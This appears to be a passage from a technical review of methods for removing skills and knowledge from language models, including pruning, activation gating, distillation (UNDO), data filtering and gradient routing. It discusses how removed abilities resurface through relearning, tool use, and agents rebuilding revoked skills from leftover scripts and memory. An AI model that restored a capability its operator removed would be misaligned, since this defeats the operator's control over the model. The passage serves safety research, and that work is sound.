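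The main experiment used ToolAlpaca, which has 495 tools and 3,975 training examples, and removed a fifth of the tools from a model with 7 billion parameters. The preference-trained version lowered the score on forgotten tools from 75.7 to 28.7, while the score on retained tools rose from 73.1 to 75.1. On a separate test set, the score fell from 60.0 to 53.4, though another table gives 58.4 for what seems to be the same model.

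Cheng and Amiri also trained a model without the forgotten tools, which is close to an oracle, and it scored 38.5 on them, presumably because it could work out many requests from its experience with similar tools. ToolDelete's score of 28.7 is about ten points lower, which is an improvement under the capability definition and an error under data deletion.

Cheng and Amiri looked for traces of the tool by adapting a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether something was in a model's training data. The standard attack trains some models with a given example and others without it, records each group's loss on that example, and checks which group the tested model resembles. For tools, they had GPT-4 write new requests that varied in format, purpose and difficulty, so that the attack would detect knowledge of the tool rather than memory of particular examples.

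With false alarms held to 1%, the attack had a detection rate of 14% for the preference-trained version, 15% for the model that never learned the tools, and 21% after gradient ascent. The 15% rate is odd because that model had no tool training to detect, so a well-calibrated attack should flag it only about 1% of the time. This makes the small differences between the methods hard to interpret. The attack also measures loss on written examples and does not check whether the model can complete a task with the tool. Cheng and Amiri leave tests of relearning to future work.

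Changing the weights may not be enough to remove a skill from an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools and stored notes. *OBLIVION (2026)* studies agents whose operator has revoked a skill, and measures whether they can rebuild it from leftover helper scripts, memory entries and records of earlier tasks. A forget set for the weights would not cover these materials.

### Removing code while keeping the skill

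Unlearning for source code usually has the opposite aim. The developer wants the model to stop reproducing certain code, perhaps because it is copyrighted, but still program as well as before. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues used 100 files from a public code collection as one forget set. They made a second from 1,916 insecure snippets and a third from calls to outdated software libraries.

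They first tried four existing methods, including gradient ascent and DPO, on the copyrighted files. All four reached about 90% forgetting, but by then the models could solve almost none of the problems in a standard programming test. Some returned nothing, some repeated a symbol, and some wrote code with syntax errors. So unlearning a hundred files was enough to destroy a skill that nobody meant to remove, even with DPO, which had left coding intact when Xie and colleagues used it on MBPP. The two experiments used different models, data and settings, but together they show that a zero on a programming test can come from a model that has lost a skill or from one that has stopped producing sensible text.

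Jiang and colleagues blame the forget loss, which penalises whole snippets, including the ordinary grammar that any valid code needs. Their method, PROD, works on one token at a time. Suppose the protected file continues with the variable name "total", and the model gives "total" a probability of 0.6, "sum" 0.3 and "result" 0.1. PROD sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. It also discards very improbable tokens, which might otherwise gain from the rescaling, and then trains the model to match the new probabilities. The model learns to avoid the protected text by writing the next most likely code, which is usually still valid.

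On all three forget sets, PROD balanced forgetting and programming ability better than the other methods. When an attacker supplied the opening of a protected file, the similarity between the model's continuation and the original stayed below 0.05 with PROD but exceeded 0.3 with the other methods. PROD does not bring the model closer to losing the skill of programming, because it preserves every acceptable alternative to the code it removes. In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying difficulty to computational patterns shared by the code to forget and the code to keep. Their method steers the model's activations while it writes and leaves the weights unchanged.

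### Hacking as a multiple-choice test

The usual stand-in for hacking skill is WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the weapons benchmark by Li, Pan and colleagues. According to *ICCU (2026)*, it has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The questions mostly test knowledge of attacks and cover only parts of the skill of carrying one out.

Some of the questions aren't about attacks at all. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (2026)*, human raters went through 128 of them and judged that 20 tested no dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file, and another asks which program compresses files. The model in that study began with 58% accuracy. If it kept this accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

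$$\frac{0.25\cdot 108+0.58\cdot 20}{128}\approx 0.30.$$

The ideal result is therefore about 30%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that falls to 25% has probably lost some everyday computing knowledge too.

The forget set also matches the test poorly. *SHRED (2026)* compares the benchmark's cybersecurity texts with the correct answers to the questions, and estimates from shared keywords that the texts could teach at most 46.1% of them. Even that figure is too high, because it counts coincidental matches. For example, one answer says that a password contains a "special" character, and it is matched to a text about attacks on computer memory that happens to use the same word. If accuracy falls to near chance after unlearning on these texts, the effect must have spread well beyond them. The score alone cannot show whether it spread through the subject of hacking or into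 computing generally.

Researchers nevertheless draw conclusions about ability from written questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection (2026)* reports a fall from 43.10% to 26.47% and takes this as a sign that one mechanism works for both removing memorised text and "capability control". The weights did not change, so whatever skill the model had is still in them. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics (2025)* breaks knowledge of cyberattacks down into separate concepts and techniques, because one overall figure can hide what the model still knows. This is more detailed, but it apparently still relies on written questions.

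A practical test would give the unlearned model a computer and a target. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report (2026)*, which isn't about unlearning, lists WMDP-Cyber as "knowledge-based" and describes a separate test in which a model uses a command line and Python to solve security challenges, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Tools could especially matter for an unlearned model. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools (2026)* found that models that could no longer recall a fact often recovered it when they worked as agents and could look things up.

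A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests an unlearned model on practical security tasks of this kind. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense (2026)*, a survey, notes that existing evaluations check a model's outputs under fixed prompts, and that the field still needs tests against attackers who know which unlearning method the developer used.

The nearest case is a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro reported that Anthropic said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic did not call this unlearning, and the reported statement does not describe a method. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was about as good at cyber tasks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and more capable overall. This would be expected if the efforts had worked, but cyber ability may have improved less than other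 abilities in that release anyway. Anthropic later found the next model, Opus 4.8, somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations when both ran without safeguards. Measuring the effect of the training would require a second Opus 4.7, trained identically except for the attempt to reduce its cyber skills.

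## Switching off the parts of a network that a skill uses

Gradient ascent, RMU and the subtraction of add-ons all change a model by training it further. Other methods require no further training. The developer runs the model on examples of a skill, records which parts of the network are active, and disables those parts or intervenes when they become active. This can work only to the extent that different skills use different parts of the network.

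Most of these methods look at the feed-forward layers. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, attention layers carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. A basic feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFL}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,z).$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ turns it into a longer list with one entry per neuron. Each entry, called the neuron's pre-activation, is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$. The function $\sigma$ turns each pre-activation into the neuron's activation by moving negative values to or near zero and leaving large positive ones almost unchanged. $W_{\text{down}}$ then turns the activations into a list of the original length. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the output, multiplied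 by its activation, so a neuron at zero adds nothing. Newer models multiply each activation by a second weighted sum, but each neuron still adds a scaled copy of its fixed pattern to the output.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots made an early attempt to remove a skill in this way, first presented at a workshop in 2023. They measured a neuron's importance to a dataset $D$ by the average size of its activation $z(d)$ over the $\#D$ tokens of the dataset:

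$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d\in D}|z(d)|.$$

They then compared the forget and retain sets:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1 and is likely to survive, even though it is just as active on code.

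The pruning program calculates every neuron's score from a sample of 100,000 token predictions and deletes the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. It deletes a neuron by setting the weights into and out of it to zero. The program then recalculates the scores on the pruned model and repeats the process, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all 50 steps, until no feed-forward neurons were left, and measured the model after each one. A developer using the method would stop when performance on the retain set fell too far.

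The experiments covered models from four families, OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code filtered out. In the largest OPT model, accuracy on code fell by about 35% when accuracy on other text fell by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%, which is a heavy collateral loss.

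Accuracy here means how often the model's top guess for the next token is right. This is a poor measure of programming ability, because many of the most common tokens in Python files are spaces, line breaks and punctuation. A program with one wrong token in ten will rarely run, so the model probably lost the ability to write working code well before its accuracy disappeared.

Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping ordinary text. (A later study, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), looks for neurons specific to one programming language and tests them by switching them off.) Targets were easier to separate in image classifiers. In one of them, accuracy on pictures of rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. Pruning attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut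 the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, with slightly worse performance on ordinary text.

Deleting feed-forward neurons was much more selective than deleting attention neurons in OPT-1.3B, but the two were equally selective in Pythia-1.4B. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. OPT's developers used it and Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to have the opposite effect, because it should encourage a network to keep spare copies of a skill. The model families also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

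They also hypothesise that pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They didn't run a relearning test, because of the cost of retraining, so the hypothesis remains untested. One reason to doubt it is that other parts of the network tend to take over from pruned ones, which is why they prune in small steps.

### Neuron Adjust

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li and colleagues examined two neurons in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, while it worked on coding problems from MBPP and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Both neurons responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, but they also responded to numbers. Deleting either one to remove the model's coding skill could therefore damage its arithmetic.

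Their first method, Neuron Adjust, keeps the neurons and changes their values while the model runs. It runs the model on both datasets and records each neuron's pre-activations. It summarises these as two normal distributions, one for the skill to retain (mean $\mu_r$, standard deviation $\sigma_r$) and one for the skill to forget (mean $\mu_f$, standard deviation $\sigma_f$). It selects the neurons whose two means differ most. In the coding and mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues tried selecting 0.5%, 1.5% and 3% of the neurons.

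When a selected neuron later has the pre-activation $v$, the method calculates how probable that value is under each distribution (strictly, the probability density), which gives $p_r$ and $p_f$. If $p_r$ is at least as large as $p_f$, the value stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability $q = p_f/(p_r+p_f)$, the method replaces it with

$$v' = 2\mu_r - \left(\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}\,\sigma_r + \mu_r\right).$$

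The part in brackets moves the value to the same relative position in the retain distribution. Subtracting the result from $2\mu_r$ then reflects it across the retain mean.

Suppose a neuron has a retain mean of 0, a forget mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and its pre-activation is 2.5. The densities are $p_r \approx 0.018$ and $p_f \approx 0.352$, so the value is much more typical of the forgotten skill, and $q \approx 0.95$. The value lies 0.5 above the forget mean. Moving it to the same position relative to the retain mean gives 0.5, and reflection turns this into −0.5. So the neuron's value becomes −0.5 with a probability of about 0.95 and otherwise stays at 2.5.

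The reflection makes the size of the change depend on the evidence. In this example, a value of 1.1, which is only slightly more typical of the forgotten skill, would become 0.9, while a value of 4 would become −2. Li and colleagues call this an adaptive penalty.

Adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting and had little effect on scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, but coding performance fell slightly when coding was the skill to keep. The method also cannot detect text that belongs to neither dataset, so it may change neurons during an unrelated task if their values resemble those seen with the forgotten skill.

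### Key Space Detection

Li and colleagues' second method considers all the neurons in a layer together. They call the list of activations just before $W_{\text{down}}$ the key vector, because feed-forward layers can be viewed as memories in which the activations determine what the layer retrieves. They noticed that queries of the same kind produce key vectors that lie close together, and they draw a box around those vectors.

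To build the box, Key Space Detection runs the model on the forget set and records the key vector at the last token of each query. For each neuron $i$, it calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the recorded values. A new key vector $v$ is inside the box if

$$\mu_i - k\sigma_i < v_i < \mu_i + k\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i.$$

With two neurons the box is a rectangle, and the same rule applies to thousands of neurons. The number $k$ sets the size of the box. While the model writes, a program checks the key vector at every step. If the vector falls inside the box, the program stops the model and replaces its output with "Your query is not valid."

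In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box built from mathematics questions contained nearly all of them at $k = 15$. Somewhat larger boxes contained all the mathematics questions and none of the coding ones, which began to fall inside only when $k$ passed 20. The box has to extend about 15 standard deviations in every direction because a single unusual value among thousands of neurons is enough to put a query outside it.

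Li and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-2B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Key Space Detection did best. For most tasks, it cut the score on the target skill by over 80%, and cut scores on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. These figures are favourable because Li and colleagues reported the best of three runs and chose $k$ so that forgetting at least matched the best result of Neuron Adjust. The method can also use several boxes at once. The table shows results for Llama 3 70B before and after they blocked mathematics and coding together.

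| | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 64.9% |
| With Key Space Detection | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 64.8% |

These scores measure how well the detector recognises the questions. Key Space Detection is a gate that blocks the questions it recognises, so the weights keep the skill. The remaining 8.1% on GSM8K, about a sixth of the original score, comes from questions that the detector missed and the model solved as usual.

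The questions in GSM8K and MBPP are also so different that a filter using a few keywords might separate them nearly as well. The published tests don't include a word problem whose answer has to be a program, a request for a spreadsheet formula, or a broken script pasted into a long conversation about something else, all of which would be harder to classify.

Li and colleagues point out that the method cannot harm queries outside the box. For the same reason, it misses programming requests that fall outside it. A larger box would catch more of them but also block more harmless queries. The researchers found no automatic way to choose the box's size, and they warn that the queries for a skill may not form a simple shape.

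### Seven languages

In the same study, Li and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B forget individual languages. They used MLQA, a test in which a model answers questions about passages in seven languages: English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. For each language, they used its passages as the forget set, applied each method, and tested the model in all seven. The results form a matrix with a row for each forgotten language and a column for each tested one. Ideally, scores would fall steeply on the diagonal, where the two languages are the same, and not change elsewhere.

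Applying Neuron Adjust to 5% of the neurons came close to this for English, Spanish and Hindi. When the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, scores in at least one other language also fell significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may use a shared set of neuron values for these languages.

Key Space Detection did less damage to the other languages. Li and colleagues report on their project page that, for most languages, it lowered the score on the target language by more than 60% and scores on the others by less than 12%. This is weaker than their main result, which is odd because the method relies on detection, and the language of a passage is one of the easiest things to detect.

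The MMLU scores raise a more serious doubt. Li and colleagues tested the model on MMLU after removing each language and reported a fall of less than 5% with both methods. English was one of the seven languages, and MMLU is in English, so a model that could no longer understand English could not have kept its score. The methods must therefore have disrupted the model's ability to answer MLQA questions in English while leaving its comprehension of the language mostly intact.

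### Why coding and mathematics came apart in only one direction

Li and colleagues also ran selective pruning for comparison. It could remove mathematics and keep coding. When they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense, even when they deleted only 0.01% of its neurons. That is about 46 of the nearly half a million feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B.

Their explanation is that the two skills probably share neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report independent evidence of sharing in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the difference between the answers, and kept the top 0.1%.

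Han and colleagues found that arithmetic, logic and code tasks relied on many of the same neurons. Across all the tasks, the average overlap was 12.9% between tasks of the same broad kind (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning) and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. When the researchers disabled the top neurons for one formal reasoning task, accuracy fell by an average of 32.0% on the other formal reasoning tasks, compared with 3.0% on tasks of other kinds. Disabling the neurons used for coding would therefore probably spare grammar and social reasoning but damage some arithmetic and logic skills. Most of the code tasks involved giving the output of short Python functions, so the result may not hold equally for writing programs.

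Shared neurons alone don't explain the asymmetry, however, because deleting the mathematics neurons should then damage coding too. Perhaps coding depends on mathematics more than the reverse, since a program often needs arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning, while a word problem needs no knowledge of Python. But a model that had lost both skills should still give wrong answers in readable English, and this one produced nonsense.

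An observation by Pochinkov and Schoots may explain the nonsense. When they pruned Llama 2 7B to reduce toxicity, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons did little harm at first. After a second step of the same size, the MMLU score fell to zero and the model could barely predict ordinary text. They suspected that they had deleted a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which affect how the network rescales its numbers between layers. If some such neurons are more active on code than on mathematics, pruning would delete them early when the aim is to remove coding, but not when it is to remove mathematics. This would explain both the nonsense and the asymmetry, but Li and colleagues don't report which neurons the pruning deleted.

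The number of deleted neurons can't be the whole reason, because Han and colleagues disabled a share ten times as large and mostly damaged only related tasks. They usually replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the other problem in the pair, but setting it to zero gave similar results. The choice of neurons probably matters more. Selective pruning ranks neurons by how active they are, while Han and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on the answer. A neuron that is very active on code may be one that the whole network depends on.

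Another approach is to avoid changing the parts of the network that different skills share. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a method that finds the patterns of activity common to many texts and excludes them before calculating how to change the weights. The method targets hazardous facts, so it is unclear whether it would help remove coding skills, since the common patterns may be a large part of those skills.

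### Skills in attention heads

Each attention layer consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a few heads can be essential to a skill. They switched off a small random group of heads, measured the model's score on about 100 problems, and repeated this with 100 to 400 groups. They then used regression to estimate each head's contribution, assuming that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Choosing five heads to remove from Llama 3.1 8B by testing heads one at a time, and repeating the search for each of the five, would have taken 5,120 evaluations.

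Switching off the five most important mathematics heads in that model, out of 1,024, lowered its GSM8K score by about 41 percentage points and its average on four general tests by one point. Its score on a separate arithmetic test fell by 60 points. Coding was less concentrated in a few heads. Switching off five heads lowered the model's MBPP score by only 12 points, from about 58%, though three Qwen models lost between 35 and 49 points.

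These results seem to conflict with those of Pochinkov and Schoots, who found that deleting whole heads was the least selective kind of pruning they tried. This may be because Pochinkov and Schoots chose heads by their average activity, while Bair and colleagues directly measured the effect on the score. The models and tests also differed.

Two heads accounted for most of the loss on GSM8K. An earlier study of arithmetic had identified the same two and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Much of what the model lost may therefore be the ability to do sums, rather than to work out which sums a word problem requires. Bair and colleagues also kept the heads for one task and switched off most of the others, and the model performed poorly. The heads are necessary for the skill, but much of it depends on other parts of the network, which remain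 when the heads are switched off. Bair and colleagues present the method as a way to locate skills and do not claim to have unlearned anything.

They also had to filter out what they call universal heads, since switching one off damages many skills at once. Without one of these heads, Llama 3.1 8B answered every MBPP problem with the same function, which checked whether a number was prime. Its coding scores fell by 63 points, its mathematics scores by 81 and its general scores by 38. A developer who looked only at the coding scores might mistake the head for one specific to coding.

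Bair and colleagues applied the same search to WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and found little to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, no choice of heads lowered the score much. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced WMDP scores to the level of guessing. It did the same to scores on MMLU, which uses the same question format, but did not affect other general tests. That head appears to handle knowledge questions with lettered answers, so the low WMDP score does not show that the hazardous knowledge has gone.

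## Removing a skill by distillation or during pretraining

Every method described so far starts with a model that has a skill and alters the model until it no longer shows the skill. Lee and colleagues tested the best case of this approach by training a model that had the skill to imitate an oracle model that had never learned it.

The experiment covered two kinds of skill. For languages, the original model had 100 million parameters and learned from 2 billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. The oracle had the same design but learned from 1 billion tokens of English and no Korean. For arithmetic, both models had 300 million parameters. The original model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems mixed with English text. The oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

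Lee and colleagues trained the original model to reduce the difference between its token probabilities and the oracle's, measured at each point in a text as

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the oracle's probability for token $i$, and $q_i$ is the imitating model's. If the oracle gives two tokens 0.5 each and the other model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is about 0.51. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities is called distillation. The training texts included Korean, or multiplication and division, so the student also had to copy the oracle's poor predictions on them. Training reduced the difference almost to zero.

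The student's outputs suggested that it had lost the skill. Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning the student and the oracle on the missing skill for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. The student relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle learned them.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the imitation itself might have prepared the student to relearn the skill, since the student had processed much Korean text during it. They trained a second student on the same texts with the same teacher, but from random weights. It also matched the oracle's outputs, but it learned the missing skill about as slowly as the oracle did. The two students differed only in their starting weights, so the first student's fast relearning must come from something left over in the original model's weights.

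A likely explanation is that training changes the weights only as far as the loss requires. A small change can make a model predict Korean badly by keeping its existing knowledge of Korean from affecting the output. Once the outputs match the oracle's, lowering the loss doesn't require removing that knowledge, and fine-tuning only has to reverse the small change. The relearning curves can't confirm what happens inside the network, but they do show that two models can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how easily they regain a skill. Correct behaviour therefore doesn't show that a skill has been removed. This is discouraging for methods that adjust a model's outputs, because the best they can do is match an oracle's.

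### Distilling into a fresh network

The second student also suggests a remedy, because a network that starts from random weights has no Korean to recover and its teacher's outputs don't supply any. In practice a developer has no oracle to use as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the skill in the original model with the usual unlearning methods and used that model instead. They then distilled it into a randomly initialised network of the same design. They call this Unlearn-and-Distill.

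Three methods were used to produce the teacher: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary whenever it reads text from the forget set. In the language experiment, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that gave each of roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would score about 12.45, so the teacher was close to guessing at random. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

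Distillation slowed relearning for all three methods, and some students relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, seemingly because RMU produced a worse teacher. The original model was about 87% accurate both on addition and subtraction, the skill to keep, and on multiplication and division, the skill to remove. MaxEnt left accuracy at 80% on the first and 1.3% on the second. RMU did worse on both, leaving 62% and 6.8%. A gentler RMU setting did not help, because it left 23% accuracy on multiplication and division.

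Unlearn-and-Distill needs very few labels. Only the suppression step uses examples marked as wanted or unwanted, and these amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The student then learns from ordinary unlabelled text. The disadvantage is the compute required, since Lee and colleagues trained the student for as many steps as the original model. They point out that companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and could unlearn the large model first for little extra money. That seems reasonable, but in these experiments the student was the same size as its teacher.

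### UNDO

Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, which they call UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. Instead of starting the student from random weights, it starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Suppress the skill with a method such as MaxEnt.
2. Copy the suppressed model and damage every part of the copy by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
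3. Distil the undamaged suppressed model into the damaged copy, until the copy recovers at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The formula for the damage is

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind that normally initialises a new network. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.80, the noise drawn for it is 0.5, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$. The new weight is

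$$0.4\times 0.80+0.6\times 0.1\times 0.5=0.32+0.03=0.35.$$

Nearly all of the change in this example comes from shrinking the weight. In the experiments, too, the choice of $\alpha$ had a large effect on relearning, while $\beta$ mattered much less, and shrinking without any noise could also work. With $\alpha=0$ the copy is undamaged, and with both numbers at 1 it is a new random network. By choosing how much to damage the copy, a developer can choose how much compute to spend on making relearning harder. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning increased roughly in proportion to the damage, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. The arithmetic experiment needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement.

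At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60–80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute figure compares training steps and leaves out the training of the original model, so UNDO saves compute only if the developer already has that model. Lee and colleagues also tested other methods designed to resist relearning, including one that adds noise to the activations, and these lost much more of their effect than UNDO did over 500 steps of fine-tuning.

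UNDO worked less well on a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove the biology and cybersecurity content tested by the WMDP benchmark. It slowed relearning in both subjects, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and the overall balance of forgetting and retained ability was about the same as with rival methods. They used $\alpha=0.25$ because the model could not recover from stronger damage. At 0.6, the setting that had worked for Korean and arithmetic, Gemma's MMLU score recovered only to 25%, the level of guessing.

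Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B. At $\alpha=0.6$, the language and arithmetic models needed about 35% and 20% of their pretraining data to recover. For Gemma, the same percentages would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A company could afford that, but nobody has yet shown that it would work.

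These experiments may only partly concern skills. Reading Korean is clearly open-ended, but the test measured only how well the model predicted Korean text, not whether it could answer questions or translate sentences. The arithmetic is more doubtful. Multiplication used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which allows only 400 pairs, while the training set had hundreds of thousands of questions. A model could have memorised every product, and most of the test questions would have covered the same products in different wording. Some of what the model lost may therefore have been memorised facts. WMDP, the most realistic of the three tests, mainly measures knowledge.

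### Leaving the skill out of the training data

Oracles are slow to learn the missing skill because they never had it, so a developer could try to build the released model the same way. The usual method is data filtering, in which a classifier scores each document in the pretraining data and the developer discards those that seem to teach the unwanted subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied this to biology texts that could also help someone build a weapon. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

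Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of its target, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on target, and the filter removed over 8% of the training data. Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces this waste. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to train models that lack medical knowledge but keep biology. One version leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces them with a placeholder in the input.

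The largest model in that study had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and were not noticeably worse in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford also found token filtering ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

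Both of these studies removed knowledge. A skill may be harder to filter out, because a model can learn it from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents. A few of those documents contained a phrase or two of French, and the model could later produce basic French when prompted. Python would present the same problem on a larger scale, since short pieces of code appear in many kinds of documents, including blog posts and physics papers.

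### Gradient routing

Gradient routing is meant to cope with imperfect labels. The developer keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which part of the network learns from it, then deletes that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

During training, the program works backwards from the loss through the layers and calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a number called a mask at chosen points along the way. If $a$ is the output of a layer, the program replaces it with

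$$a' = m\,a+(1-m)\,\operatorname{stop}(a),$$

where $m$ is the mask and $\operatorname{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The value of $a'$ always equals $a$, so the model's predictions are unaffected. Only the learning changes. With $m=1$ it proceeds as usual, and with $m=0$ nothing behind that point learns through it. The developer can set a different mask for each document or token.

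Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted the model to lose its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the learning from selected words in those stories into the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. Brief fine-tuning on the other stories then repaired the damage from the deletion.

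When every forest story had a label, data filtering held up best against retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, after allowing for the general harm it had done to the model. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it hurt performance on the other stories. Cloud and colleagues explain the greater removal by what they call absorption. In their account, training on the labelled stories creates features in the extra neurons that also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, so there is less training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

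In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers directed the learning from 20 virology-related tokens (words or word fragments, such as "RNA" and "vaccine") into a small group of neurons. Deleting the group hurt the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on virology text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text and then some retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology was still 0.182 above its starting value, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement made little difference, so the method had affected more than those tokens.

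Neither test is about a skill, since forests are a topic and virology is mostly knowledge. Cloud and colleagues also tested a behaviour, using a simple agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. They directed the learning from each goal into a separate module. When only the diamond module ran, the agent headed for diamonds. With 5% of the goal squares labelled during training, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. Cloud and colleagues note that this works only if the agent still acts coherently without the other module, and a more complex agent may not.

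### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the method so that the unwanted text affects the rest of the network less. In selective gradient masking, every layer reserves a few attention heads and neurons for the target. When the model trains on text labelled "forget", the program calculates all the gradients as normal, then sets those for the unreserved weights to zero. When the model trains on text that is certainly harmless, the program switches the reserved part off so the model learns to work without it. The model trains normally on all other text, including any forget text that the classifier missed. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

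One of their two tests comes close to a skill. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and then removed Spanish. Each layer reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 neurons. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

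$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The tradeoff was somewhat worse English.

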